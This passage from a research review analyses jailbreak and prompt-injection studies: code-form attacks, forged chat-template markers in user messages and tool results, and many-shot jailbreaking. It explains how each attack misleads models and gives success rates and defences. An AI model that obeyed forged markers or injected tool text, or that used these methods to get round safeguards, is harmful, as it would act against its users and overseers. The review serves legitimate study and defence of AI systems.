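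CodeMimicry's lead also depends on its repeated attempts. Across all eight models, it succeeded on 75.5% of the requests at the first attempt (302 of 400), 88.2% by the second, and 96.25% by the fifth (385 of 400). Liang and colleagues gave the automated methods five attempts but don't state how many they gave the fixed templates, which were designed to be sent once. If each template had only one attempt here too, CodeMimicry's first-attempt rate of 75.5% is the fair comparison, and it would rank third, behind CodeChameleon at 85% and EquaCode at 78.25%. Its lead would then come from learning from failures, which a fixed template can't do. That ability is useful to an attacker, but it doesn't show that CodeMimicry's programs are better disguised.

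GPT-5-chat scored all the replies, including its own, and only those with the top score counted as successes. CodeMimicry makes up to five attempts and stops at the first reply that gets the top score, so each attempt is another chance for a failure to be wrongly counted as a success.

CodeAttack's average of 28.25% is lower than the 78% from 2024, but the models, the judge, the number of requests and possibly the version of the attack all changed, so the difference doesn't show that safety training on code has improved. CodeChameleon, which is just as old, still averaged 85% on the newer models.

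The choice of requests also had a large effect. Liang and colleagues repeated the comparison with 70 requests from HarmBench, ten from each of seven categories. CodeMimicry's average hardly changed (96.07%), but CodeChameleon's fell to 71.07%, EquaCode's to 56.96% and CodeAttack's to 19.64%. On GPT-5-chat, EquaCode succeeded with 42 of 50 AdvBench requests (84%) but only 4 of 70 HarmBench requests (5.71%). Even with such small samples, this gap is far too wide to be due to chance. A success rate for EquaCode on GPT-5-chat therefore means little without the list of requests used.

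CodeMimicry provides no evidence that rarer programming languages are more dangerous. On Llama 3.3 70B, programs in Python, Julia, Go and Java all succeeded 96% to 98% of the time. However, these rates are so close to 100% that the test could hardly have detected an advantage for the rarer languages.

### Code or wording?

Liang and colleagues argue that safety training has focused so heavily on conversation that code completion is largely undefended. If that fully explained the attack's success, an unfinished program should work about as often alone as with instructions around it. They tested this on GPT-4o by changing the fixed message that accompanies each program.

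| Text around the program | Success rate (%) | Requests out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Full wording | 90 | 45 |
| Full wording, paraphrased | 72 | 36 |
| One short instruction to complete the code | 40 | 20 |
| None | 36 | 18 |
| Full wording without the order not to refuse | 32 | 16 |

On GPT-4o, the program alone succeeded on 18 of 50 requests (36%) and the full attack on 45 (90%), so more than half of the full attack's success depended on the accompanying message. The 95% intervals are far apart, at roughly 24% to 50% and 79% to 96%. The last three rows differ by no more than four requests and are effectively tied, so once the order not to refuse was gone, the rest of the wording made no measurable difference.

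That order has nothing to do with code. Ren and colleagues had listed it two years earlier among the known techniques for attacks in plain language. Much of what looks like a failure to recognise harm in a program may therefore be an older weakness, in which a model follows an instruction about the form of its reply even when this conflicts with its safety training.

Code may still be necessary for the full effect. The missing test is to put the complete wording around a plain English request. If that also succeeded 90% of the time, the program would be unnecessary, but if it succeeded only 5% of the time, the effect would depend on both the program and the wording. CodeChameleon's results for the Llama 2 models suggest the second possibility, because text and code instructions produced very different success rates. But those models are much older, and the requests were scrambled.

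CodeMimicry's programs describe the desired content in English, in comments and in the short descriptions that programmers attach to functions. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the attack depends on these passages. The 36% success rate with no accompanying message is therefore best read as the rate for requests described in English inside a program, not for code alone. It also comes from a single model, GPT-4o, which had one of the two lowest rates under the full attack. Wording might matter less on GPT-4.1, where CodeMimicry succeeded on almost every request at the first attempt.

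### When the program itself is the harm

The programs that code-form attacks produce often work. Liang and colleagues extracted the code from CodeMimicry's successful replies and found that 97.1% of it was valid Python that ran without an error. But whether code runs is a poor measure of harm. A program that stores the word "green" in a list and prints it also runs without an error, and the word is its only forbidden content.

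Other researchers study requests for programs that would do damage when run. *Good News for Script Kiddies* (2025), for example, evaluates automated exploit writing. The attacker gives a model the source code of a program with a known security flaw and asks for an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. The request can be in plain English, and the attack doesn't depend on the model misinterpreting what the user wants. The attacker gains something only if the exploit works, which a judge can't fully determine by reading the reply.

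*Usability as a Weapon* (2026) describes attacks that lead a model to write insecure software. The user asks for an ordinary program but adds requirements that push the model to leave out security measures. When the request presented security as an obstacle to flexibility, GPT-5.2-chat wrote unsafe code 98.1% of the time. This result is not evidence that code-form jailbreaks still work, because a model asked for an ordinary program has no reason to refuse. In that respect it differs from the similar rates for CodeMimicry, which come from older models. Even before any attack, DeepSeek-V3.2 produced secure code only 49.3% of the time. The weakness is in the quality of the model's programming, and more training in refusal would not necessarily fix it.

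### Replications and newer models

CodeChameleon, CodeAttack, EquaCode and CodeMimicry each compare a new attack with earlier ones, and the new attack has the highest average in each paper's comparison. Developers know how to get the best from their own method and may put less effort into the others, though this doesn't mean that the results are wrong.

The EquaCode paper takes its CodeChameleon results from the developers of FlipAttack, a rival method, who had no reason to exaggerate CodeChameleon's success. They measured a success rate of 84.62% on GPT-3.5, almost the same as the 84.8% that Lv and colleagues had reported, and 92.67% on GPT-4o, close to the 94% in the CodeMimicry comparison. They also found failures that the original paper could not have shown, with success rates of 22.27% on an earlier GPT-4 and 0.58% on Llama-3.1-405B. CodeChameleon therefore seems to be a repeatable attack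 whose success varies widely from model to model.

In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to rebuild 30 published attacks from the papers and, where available, the original code, then ran each attack under its own paper's settings. The reproduced success rates averaged 0.26 points higher than the published ones, although a typical attack differed by 5.7 points in either direction.

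This suggests that published jailbreaks usually work when others reproduce them, but an average over 30 attacks doesn't confirm that any particular attack written as code works. The average is also a weak check on whether the published rates were too generous, because Fang and colleagues kept each paper's own definition of success. The procedure also slightly favours high rates. When a rebuilt attack fell more than 10 points short of the published rate, the agents made another round of repairs and kept the new version if it did at least as well. They made no such correction when an attack's rate came out too high.

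The age of the models is a more serious limitation. The newest closed models in the CodeMimicry comparison date from 2025, and the ten models that Fang and colleagues chose for their standard test include none newer than GPT-5.1. Companies have released stronger models since then. Greater coding skill could make a model easier to attack, as the results for Vicuna suggest, while safety training that includes code could make it harder. The published rates don't show which effect has been larger.

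In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (October 2026) tested eight open-weight models with 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then under known attacks. They had not invented the attacks, which makes this a more independent test, though of jailbreaks in general. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, averaged over eleven attacks. "Wrappers and Schemas" was one of the two most successful categories. Code-form requests could plausibly belong there, but Maple and colleagues keep the attacks secret to avoid spreading them, so the result can't be counted as a replication.

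The increase of 7.57 points is much smaller than one would expect from the rates in the attack papers, partly because it averages weak attacks with strong ones and the benchmark allows no revision after a failure. The average increase was about 21 points for the three models with 31 billion parameters or fewer, which implies an average close to zero for the five larger ones. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues caution that this could be real resistance, but that the models may also have failed to understand the disguised requests, or refused because they recognised the disguise.

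## Experiments with forged template markers

Code-form requests change only the text inside the user's message. Attackers can also tamper with the chat template by removing its markers, swapping them for another model's, or typing imitations of them into a message. The first experiments with such tampering tested whether a user could get past safety training. Most of the recent ones test whether a model will mistake a stranger's text, in a web page or an email, for the user's.

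### ChatBug

In 2024, Jiang and colleagues described a weakness known as ChatBug. The model learns to answer, and to refuse, inside a fixed chat template, but users do not have to follow that template. Anyone who can send the model raw text can leave out markers or keep writing past the point where the user's message should have ended.

In the first case, format mismatch, the user removes or replaces the markers. The model trained never to name the colour green would receive "What colour is grass?" with nothing to indicate that a user has asked and an assistant should reply. In the second case, message overflow, the user's text continues into the assistant's turn. The model would receive a turn that already began with a few words agreeing to name the colour, and would have to continue from there.

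Removing every marker multiplied the probability of the first words of a harmful reply by about $10^{10}$ on average across 50 instructions. This figure is less dramatic than it sounds because the starting probability can be close to zero and a few extreme cases can dominate an average of ratios. Attack success rates are more informative. Jiang and colleagues ran the four open models themselves, so they could send any sequence. They could try both attacks on GPT-3.5 through Microsoft's Azure service, but the interfaces for Gemini and Claude allowed only message overflow.

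The rates below are for the 520 AdvBench requests, with Llama Guard 2 as the judge. The "fixed opening" is the same few agreeable words for every request, and the "tailored opening" mentions the particular request.

| Success rate (%) | Plain request | Markers removed | Fixed opening | Tailored opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 3.7 | 40.4 | 89.4 | 88.5 |
| Mistral | 22.9 | 55.6 | 83.8 | 53.9 |
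| Llama-2 | 0.0 | 12.7 | 36.4 | 20.8 |
| Llama-3 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 84.2 | 93.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3 | 76.9 | 51.0 | 58.1 |
| Gemini Pro | 2.1 | not possible | 83.5 | 83.1 |
| Claude-2.1 | 0.0 | not possible | 8.5 | 83.1 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 0.0 | not possible | 24.2 | 11.0 |

Refusing plain requests did not predict how a model would behave under attack. Llama-3 complied with none of the plain requests, but with more than nine in ten once the reply had a tailored opening. The two Claude models also complied with none of the plain requests. The tailored opening was far more effective than the fixed one on Claude-2.1, but less effective on Claude-3. The measured rates also depend on the judge. With the fixed opening, Claude-3's rate is 56.0% by phrase matching, more than double the rate by Llama Guard.

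Replacing the markers usually raised compliance much less than removing them did. Llama-3 complied with 0.2% of the requests in OpenAI's early chat template, compared with 50.0% with no markers. Mistral complied less often in either of two foreign templates (9.0% and 4.6%) than in its own. Jiang and colleagues conclude that safety training carries over from one template to another. Refusal in these models may depend on whether the text looks like a conversation, not on which markers it contains. GPT-3.5 was an exception, since Vicuna's template raised its compliance rate to 77.7%, about as high as with no markers.

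Tampering with the format also strengthened other jailbreaks. GPTFuzzer, a program that rewrites jailbreak prompts automatically, alone succeeded on 7.3% of requests to Llama-2, and removing the markers alone succeeded on 12.7%. Combining the two succeeded on 83.3%.

These results show that refusal depends partly on the template, but they are little evidence about typed imitations of its markers. A user who removes markers, or who uses an interface's own option for starting the assistant's reply, controls the real structure of the sequence without forging anything. An attacker who controls only text inside a message has to type something that looks like a marker, and the attack works only if the model treats it as one.

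### ChatInject

In *Separator Injection Attack*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters prompts that each combined two harmless tasks, such as a classification and a multiple-choice question. They measured the models' preference between the tasks on a scale from 1, where the model follows only the first instruction, to −1, where it follows only the last. Adding one user marker between the tasks moved the average from 0.25, a mild preference for the first, to −0.91, a strong preference for the last. The models may have treated everything before the new marker as already dealt with. The same effect would suit an attacker who wants an agent to drop the user's task.

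*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) places forged template markers inside a tool's result. A typical prompt injection is plain text, with an attention-grabbing sentence followed by an instruction. ChatInject formats the same words in the target model's own template, so that the opening sentence looks like a system message and the instruction looks like a user message. It does this to try to give the injected text the authority of a higher role, whereas ChatBug aimed to get a model past its safety training.

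A second version of the attack places an invented conversation in a tool result. For each malicious instruction, GPT-4.1 wrote seven turns in which a user explains why the action is necessary and an assistant agrees to it. Chang and colleagues tested these conversations with plain speaker labels and with forged markers, and measured the success rates on AgentDojo's messaging, travel and banking tasks.

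| Success rate (%) | Plain instruction | Instruction with forged markers | Plain conversation | Conversation with forged markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 17.5 | 54.8 | 60.9 | 80.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.3 | 51.4 | 3.6 | 55.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.0 | 17.2 | 1.8 | 11.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.3 | 20.3 | 17.5 | 48.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 5.9 | 29.3 | 12.3 | 13.9 |
| Grok-2 | 6.1 | 19.3 | 23.7 | 24.7 |
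| Average | 5.18 | 32.05 | 20.0 | 39.0 |

The study's best-known result is the rise in the first two columns, from 5.18% to 32.05%. These figures are averages over six open models, and the gains varied widely. The gain was 51 points for gpt-oss, which had almost never obeyed the plain instruction, and 13 points for Grok-2. Chang and colleagues note that Grok-2's template separates speakers only lightly, which may give a forged marker less authority. On the simpler InjecAgent cases, the average rose from 15.13% to 45.90%, but Grok-2 gained only about one point.

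The conversations with plain labels averaged 20.0%, so a believable exchange has an effect even without forged markers. Forged markers roughly doubled that average, but the gain varied widely between models. They added 52 points on gpt-oss and less than two on Kimi K2, where a bare instruction with markers worked better than an invented conversation. A successful injection can also visibly disrupt the user's own task. Qwen3 completed that task in 50.9% of runs under the plain injection and in 28.3% under the formatted one.

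Outsiders can't see the templates of GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Chang and colleagues tried imitations of seven open models' templates on them. The most effective imitation raised GPT-4o's rate from 6.4% to 40.1% and Grok-3's from 8.2% to 37.0%. Gemini's rate rose only from 8.2% to 10.3%, and five of the seven imitations lowered it. Picking the best of seven somewhat overstates the attack's effect, but the increases for GPT-4o and Grok-3 are too large for that to explain them.

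ChatInject shows that imitation markers work but not why, because every variation changes both the marker's text and its token IDs. In one test from the study's appendix, replacing the letters in the markers with look-alike characters from other alphabets lowered the success rate on Qwen3 from 54.8% to 17.5%, the same rate as the plain injection. Zhan and colleagues point out that this test can't separate the two causes either, because the altered marker was no longer the same string and no longer became a reserved token.

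### The same characters in two encodings

In September 2026, Zhan and colleagues separated these causes by keeping every character fixed and changing only the token numbers. Their attacker controls the text of one tool result but not how the server encodes it. They compared four conditions:

- **Reserved:** each forged marker becomes a reserved token, as it does under default settings.
- **Split:** the same marker becomes several ordinary tokens.
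- **Matched:** the markers stay reserved, but ordinary words at the start of the tool result break into unusual pieces, until the total number of tokens equals that in Split.
- **Plaintext:** the same instruction has speaker labels in plain words and no forged markers.

The third condition is needed because splitting a marker does two things. It removes the reserved token, and it adds between 7 and 33 tokens, depending on the model. Longer and stranger token sequences can change a model's behaviour by themselves. Matched has that disturbance without the loss of the reserved token, so the difference between Matched and Split isolates what the reserved token is worth to the attacker. Zhan and colleagues call it the identity gap:

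$$\Delta = \text{ASR}(\text{Matched}) - \text{ASR}(\text{Split})$$

where ASR is the attack success rate. They used 400 InjecAgent cases of each kind, those that ask for a harmful action (direct harm) and those that ask for private data (data stealing).

| Success rate (%) | Plaintext | Split | Matched | Reserved | Identity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, direct harm | 51.6 | 39.7 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 58.2 |
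| Llama-3.1-8B, data stealing | 53.4 | 49.1 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5, direct harm | 0.0 | 11.1 | 71.1 | 71.5 | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5, data stealing | 8.0 | 27.2 | 92.7 | 92.3 | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B, direct harm | 31.1 | 26.2 | 84.8 | 85.0 | 58.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B, data stealing | 57.8 | 39.3 | 78.6 | 76.9 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, direct harm | 20.4 | 75.3 | 83.4 | 84.8 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, data stealing | 41.6 | 89.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 0.5 |

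All three conditions contain the same characters. In the first row, the attack with reserved tokens succeeded 98.2% of the time (about 393 of the 400 cases). Adding 31 to 33 tokens by breaking up ordinary words lowered the rate only slightly, to 97.8%. When the markers were encoded as ordinary tokens, the rate fell to 39.7%, or about 159 cases. The identity gap is the difference between these last two rates (58.2 points before rounding).

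On Llama-3.1, the plain injection succeeded 51.6% of the time, and the injection with markers in ordinary tokens did about 12 percentage points worse. The text of the markers therefore didn't help the attacker, and the template's advantage of about 47 points over plain text came entirely from the reserved tokens.

GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B also had large gaps, and every gap except the one for Qwen3-8B on data stealing was statistically significant in every repeated run. Split disturbs the text at the marker itself, while Matched disturbs it about 25 tokens earlier. To check whether this difference explained the gap, Zhan and colleagues moved the extra tokens right next to the marker. The gap barely changed on GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B. On Llama-3.1, it fell from 58 points to a still-large 44 when the extra tokens came just after the marker. A second program for running the models gave almost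 the same gap on Llama-3.1 (55.0 points, against 55.2 with vLLM on the same cases), so the effect isn't specific to vLLM.

Qwen3-8B behaved differently. On direct harm, splitting the markers reduced the attack's success rate by only 8.1 points, and the split version still beat the plain injection by 55 points. This model responds to the marker's text. Capitalising one letter in each split marker reduced success by 39 points on Qwen3-8B, but by less than 10 points, if at all, on the other models. Splitting the markers had a larger effect on the larger Qwen3-32B, where it reduced success on direct harm by 18.0 points.

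The smaller Qwen model relies on its reasoning to do this. It normally writes out its reasoning before it acts. When Zhan and colleagues turned this off, the success rate for split markers on direct harm fell from 75.3% to 35.8%. The rates with reserved tokens rose slightly, and the identity gap grew from 8.1 to 49.8 points. They argue that a reserved marker appears in fine-tuning only where a real message begins, so the model learns to act on it immediately. When the marker arrives in ordinary tokens, the model has to use its reasoning to infer from the text that a new message seems to have started. A later experiment, in which they replaced only the marker's internal representation, supports their explanation for reserved markers.

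In these cases, the model reasoned before acting, and this helped the attacker because it led the model to a sensible conclusion from false evidence.

The gaps are smaller on AgentDojo, where the agent has to carry out the attacker's whole task and the attack works less often to begin with. Over 409 pairs of user and attacker tasks, the gap was 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 on Qwen3-32B. On the banking tasks, Llama-3.1 carried out the attacker's goal in 22.5% of runs with reserved tokens and in 6.7% with split markers. A small gap can therefore mean that most of the successful attacks disappeared.

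### The dispute with Deng and colleagues

Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already made this comparison on Qwen3-8B in *Automating agent hijacking via structural template injection*. According to Zhan and colleagues, when Deng and colleagues split each marker into single characters, the probability that the model would choose the attacker's tool fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Deng and colleagues concluded that the attack relies on text that looks like a tag rather than on reserved tokens.

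Zhan and colleagues repeated the character-by-character split on their own cases. On Qwen3-8B, it lowered the success rate of direct-harm attacks by 54 percentage points. They also wrote the beginning of a tool call for the model and recorded the probability of each tool name coming next. On Qwen3-8B, the probability of the attacker's tool barely changed, from 99.998% to 99.860%, even though the attacks failed far more often. On Llama-3.1, it fell from 95.5% to 55.7%.

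The two kinds of result are compatible because they measure different things. Once a tool call has begun, Qwen3-8B is almost certain to name the attacker's tool, so that probability is already too high to show an effect. The success rate also depends on whether the model's reasoning leads to a tool call at all. Zhan and colleagues also examined case selection, since Deng and colleagues had kept only cases in which the formatted attack worked and a plain injection failed. Selecting cases in a similar way raised the gap on Qwen3-8B from 8.1 to 12.8 points, so selection doesn't explain the missing effect.

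This explanation of the number is convincing, but it is not quite a replication, because Deng and colleagues used an automatic search to optimise their payload (the text that the attacker plants), while Zhan and colleagues used a fixed one. The earlier conclusion was also partly right about Qwen3-8B, since most of the attack on that model does come from text when its reasoning is on and the markers are in the tokenizer's usual pieces. But it would be a mistake to extend that conclusion to other models, or to take a probability near 100% as evidence that the encoding makes no difference.

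### Ordinary text that still passes for a marker

Edelman and colleagues published a less reassuring result about ordinary tokens in October 2026. A model could always identify the speaker correctly by looking back to the latest reserved marker and ignoring any text that only resembles one. They tested whether current closed models do this, using injections that simulate the rest of a conversation. The planted text follows the genuine tool result and imitates the model's reply, then a new request from the user. Its forged markers should reach the model only as ordinary tokens.

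The experiments used tasks from AgentDojo's "workspace" group, with more than a hundred random pairs of user and attacker tasks for each model. In the control condition, the real user asked for the malicious task after the model had finished an ordinary one. In the injection condition, the planted text contained the same kind of request. The ratio of injected to direct compliance is the compliance rate in the injection condition divided by the rate in the control condition.

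| | Real user asks (%) | Injected text asks (%) | Ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6 | 29.7 | 103.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9 | 45.2 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8 | 47.8 | 96.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6 | 61.7 | 92.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5 | 43.2 | 65.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8 | 22.0 | 63.1 |

The ratio corrects for tasks that a model would decline, or fail to complete, no matter who asked. Claude Opus 5 carried out 29.7% of the injected tasks and 28.6% when the real user asked, so the low rate for injected tasks is not evidence that it resisted the forged speaker. Edelman and colleagues don't believe that Opus 5 trusts injected text more than its user, since a ratio of 100% is within the margin of error.

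Claude Sonnet 5's results show why both figures are necessary. It carried out more of the injected tasks than Opus 5 (43.2%), so an attacker would have achieved more, but its ratio was only 65.9%. Sonnet 5 distinguished the two speakers better and was more willing to do what either of them asked. Because the ratio compares two totals, it doesn't establish that a model carried out the same tasks in both conditions, and it is less stable when the control rate is low.

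In a second test, Edelman and colleagues drew both the user's task and the attacker's from a pool of 24 short tasks, which Claude Opus 5 wrote for agents that handle bank accounts, documents, calendars, email or climate control. Some, such as wiring money to an outside account, would be harmful if a stranger requested them. The injection succeeded 100% of the time on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, 98.8% on Claude Sonnet 5, and 98.5% on Gemini 3.5 Flash. It succeeded 72.5% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had shown no comparable resistance on AgentDojo.

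These rates apply when an attacker can place any text in a tool result exactly as written. AgentDojo normally formats tool results as YAML, which marks or alters some characters. With YAML, the ratio for GPT-5.4 was 86.6%, but the attack did not succeed on Claude Opus 5. With JSON, another common format, the ratios were 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Opus 5. How a developer formats tool results can therefore determine whether a particular attack works, but neither format protected both models.

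### Who said what

Edelman and colleagues also studied which clues models use to identify a speaker. In their "Who Said What" test, a model receives a prepared conversation and a few words that occur in it exactly once, and answers yes or no to whether the message containing them was a tool's result. No tool is involved and nothing is harmful, so the test measures how the model attributes text separately from whether it is willing to act on it.

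In one version, the researchers combine the text of several consecutive messages from a real conversation into a single message, without any markers between them. Only the content is misleading, because a sentence that sounds like a user's request may now be part of a tool's result. In the other version, the messages contain random web text, and the researchers put forged markers around part of it. The text gives no hint of who wrote it, so the only misleading signal is the structure.

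Misleading content and forged structure both caused errors, in proportions that varied by model. Forged structure deceived Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content hardly ever did. GPT-5.4 made more errors from content than from structure. The open model Qwen3.5-27B answered every ordinary question correctly, but got every question wrong when the content was misleading or when the markers imitated its own template. The full attack supplies both kinds of clue, which helps explain why it works so widely.

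The error rates are less certain than the fact that the errors occur. The results changed with the wording of the question, and Edelman and colleagues warn against inferring a strong trade-off between the two weaknesses. For the structure test, they tried several styles of marker on each model and kept the most effective, so the rate from that test is a best case for the attacker. A wrong answer about the speaker might not lead to a wrong action, although wrong answers and wrong actions went together on two open models.

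### Where the studies conflict

Zhan and colleagues found that encoding markers as ordinary text removes most of the attack's effect on three of the four model families. Edelman and colleagues cite this result, but reply that models remain vulnerable to forged markers "when implemented correctly". Much of this disagreement is about emphasis, since Zhan and colleagues never found that markers encoded as ordinary text are harmless. Such markers still worked in 39.7% of Llama-3.1's direct-harm cases and 75.3% of Qwen3-8B's. Edelman and colleagues did not test reserved tokens, so their study can't show how much more dangerous those would have been.

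The results still disagree about the size of the effect. The rate with reserved tokens can serve as a rough stand-in for full trust. When the markers become ordinary text, the share of that rate that remains on direct harm is 16% for GLM-4.5, 31% for Seed-OSS-36B, 40% for Llama-3.1 and 89% for Qwen3-8B. The ratios for the six closed models range from 63% to 104%. Only Qwen3-8B falls in that range, although the two scales are not identical, because a reserved marker is not a real user.

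Differences between the models could explain this, since no model appears in both main comparisons. The closed models are newer and may infer a false change of speaker from the text, as Qwen3-8B does when it reasons. If so, better reasoning could make correct encoding less protective. But the evidence is mixed. GLM-4.5 also reasons before it acts, yet it has one of the largest gaps, and the gap on direct harm is wider for Qwen3-32B than for Qwen3-8B.

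The payloads also differ. Zhan and colleagues used one fixed block of text for each model family, with the attacker's instruction in a false system message, while Edelman and colleagues simulated a conversation that continues naturally. Two of Zhan and colleagues' checks suggest that the choice of payload matters. On Qwen3-8B, a block with an invented assistant reply followed by a user's request succeeded about 94% of the time under every encoding, which eliminated the gap between encodings. On GLM-4.5, changing the false speaker from system to user raised the success of split markers from 11.4% to 35.8%. Llama-3.1 was much less sensitive, and its gap stayed between 54 and 62 points with all three blocks tested. Zhan and colleagues also found that attackers who search for substitutes for the markers can regain much of the success they lose to correct encoding.

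The studies also differ in their threat model, meaning what they let the attacker do. Zhan and colleagues ran the models themselves and could verify every token number. Outsiders can't observe how a hosted service encodes its input, so Edelman and colleagues rely on the design of modern templates, in which text from a tool can't become a reserved token. If a flaw in a provider's software lets this happen, some of their successes would belong in the Reserved column. Nothing in the study suggests such a flaw, and several companies would need to have one to explain the whole pattern.

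These differences probably explain a good part of the conflict, but no experiment has measured how much. The most useful experiment would run the simulated conversations on Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B under both encodings. An AI company could make the same comparison on its closed models, since it controls their tokenizer. Until then, the results support encoding markers as ordinary text on self-hosted models, though not as the only protection. This encoding removed most of the default attack's effect on three of four model families.

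### From prompt injection back to jailbreaks

Nearly all of this recent evidence concerns prompt injection, where the attacker wants the user's authority. A user attempting a jailbreak already has that authority, so forging a user message would gain them nothing, even if the model consistently mistook it for a real one.

A model can also mistake who is speaking and still decline a request, and the AgentDojo results of Edelman and colleagues are consistent with this. Claude Opus 5 failed to carry out about 70% of tasks, whether they came from the real user or were injected with a forged speaker. Some of those failures may be tasks it couldn't complete rather than ones it declined.

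A jailbreaking user might still gain something by imitating a role other than their own. A false system message could claim higher authority, and a false assistant turn could suggest that the model had already agreed. ChatBug shows that placing the opening of a reply in the real assistant turn was very effective on models from 2024 and before. The injection studies provide only weak evidence about whether a typed imitation of that turn has the same effect on current models. One of Zhan and colleagues' alternative blocks ended with a false assistant turn that agreed to the instruction. Written in ordinary tokens, it succeeded on 37.5% of Llama-3.1's direct-harm cases, no better than the original block's 39.6%.

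That result may not carry over to questions a model has been trained to refuse. Llama-3.1 followed about half of the plain injections in these cases, so refusal was not the main obstacle. A direct test would place forged markers in a user's own message, with requests that current models reliably refuse, and compare both encodings with the plain request. *MetaBreak* (2026), which both teams cite, studies jailbreaks of hosted services through special tokens.

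## Experiments with example-based attacks in short contexts

An example-based attack goes further than a forged assistant turn by suggesting that the model always agrees, not just that it has agreed once. For example, a user of the model trained never to name the colour green could send a message made up mostly of invented exchanges, in which someone asks the colour of a lime, a frog or an emerald and an assistant answers "green". The message would then end with the user's actual question, "What colour is grass?"

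The model would probably refuse that question if it were asked alone. Each invented exchange strengthens a pattern in which the assistant answers "green", which tends to make a refusal less likely.

A short context window could protect a model against this, but only if the attack needs more demonstrations than the window can hold.

### From ten demonstrations to hundreds

Wei, Wang and Wang described a version with only a few demonstrations in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023). Zheng, Pang and colleagues give conflicting accounts of its success in *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses* (2024). They credit it with a success rate of 58% on Llama-2 and 46% on GPT-4 with ten demonstrations, but also say that their own near-zero rates on Llama-2-7B agree with what Wei and colleagues had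 reported.

During 2023, the largest context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to millions, which allowed much longer attacks. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested prompts with up to hundreds of demonstrations, written by a model without safety training. The researchers shuffled the demonstrations, laid them out as one long dialogue and put the real question at the end. The table gives the success rates on Claude 2.0 for four kinds of harmful question.

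| Demonstrations | Violent or hateful (%) | Deceptive (%) | Discriminatory (%) | Illegal or regulated goods (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

The judge was Claude 2.0 itself, with a dozen labelled examples in its prompt, and it agreed with human labels about 98% of the time. Its error rate of about 2% is larger than any of the success rates for eight demonstrations, which are effectively zero. The increase from 32 demonstrations upward is far too large for judge error to explain.

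Other behaviour needed fewer demonstrations. About eight were enough to make Claude 2.0 insult users who had asked harmless questions, with a success rate above 50%. The number of demonstrations needed therefore depends on the behaviour the attacker wants, presumably because a model resists some behaviours more strongly than others.

### The power law

Success rates say little when an attack almost never works, since 0% could mean that the model is close to complying or nowhere near it. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that the model assigned to particular harmful replies written in advance. They found that it followed a power law:

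$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\text{harmful reply} \mid n \text{ demonstrations})\right] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

Here $n$ is the number of demonstrations, and $P$ is the probability the model assigns to the harmful reply given those demonstrations. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many questions and sets of demonstrations. The left side is zero when the reply is certain and grows as the reply becomes less likely. On the right, $C$ sets the height of the curve, $\alpha$ sets how quickly it falls as $n$ increases, and $K$ is the level it approaches when $n$ is very large. If $K$ is zero, the curve is a straight line with slope $-\alpha$ on logarithmic axes.

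*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports the same relationship for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Anil and colleagues also found it on harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions, so the relationship seems to hold for learning from examples in general.

As a hypothetical example of the law, suppose that the reply is one word, $K$ is zero and $\alpha$ is 0.5. If $C$ is 4, the right-hand side after 11 demonstrations is $4/\sqrt{11}$, or about 1.21, so the probability of the forbidden word is $e^{-1.21}$, or about 30%. A model with much stronger resistance might have a $C$ of 40.

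| Demonstrations | Probability if $C = 4$ | Probability if $C = 40$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | practically zero |
| 11 | 30% | 0.0006% |
| 27 | 46% | 0.05% |
| 205 | 76% | 6% |

Both columns follow the same law with the same $\alpha$. In the right-hand column, the attack would look useless for dozens of demonstrations and then start to work, although nothing changes suddenly. The success rates on Claude 2.0 have a similar shape. But they can't be calculated from the law, because it describes the probability of one particular reply, and a model that complies could give many different replies.

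Anil and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning, including safety training, mainly raised $C$ and didn't reduce $\alpha$. They concluded that current training was enough to stop short versions of the attack but would fail in long contexts. Anthropic's post on the same research, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), says a model will probably still refuse after a handful of invented dialogues, and that the simplest way to prevent the attack entirely is to limit the context window.

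### How many demonstrations fit

The number of demonstrations that fit in a context window is

$$n_{\max} = \left\lfloor \frac{W - R}{d} \right\rfloor$$

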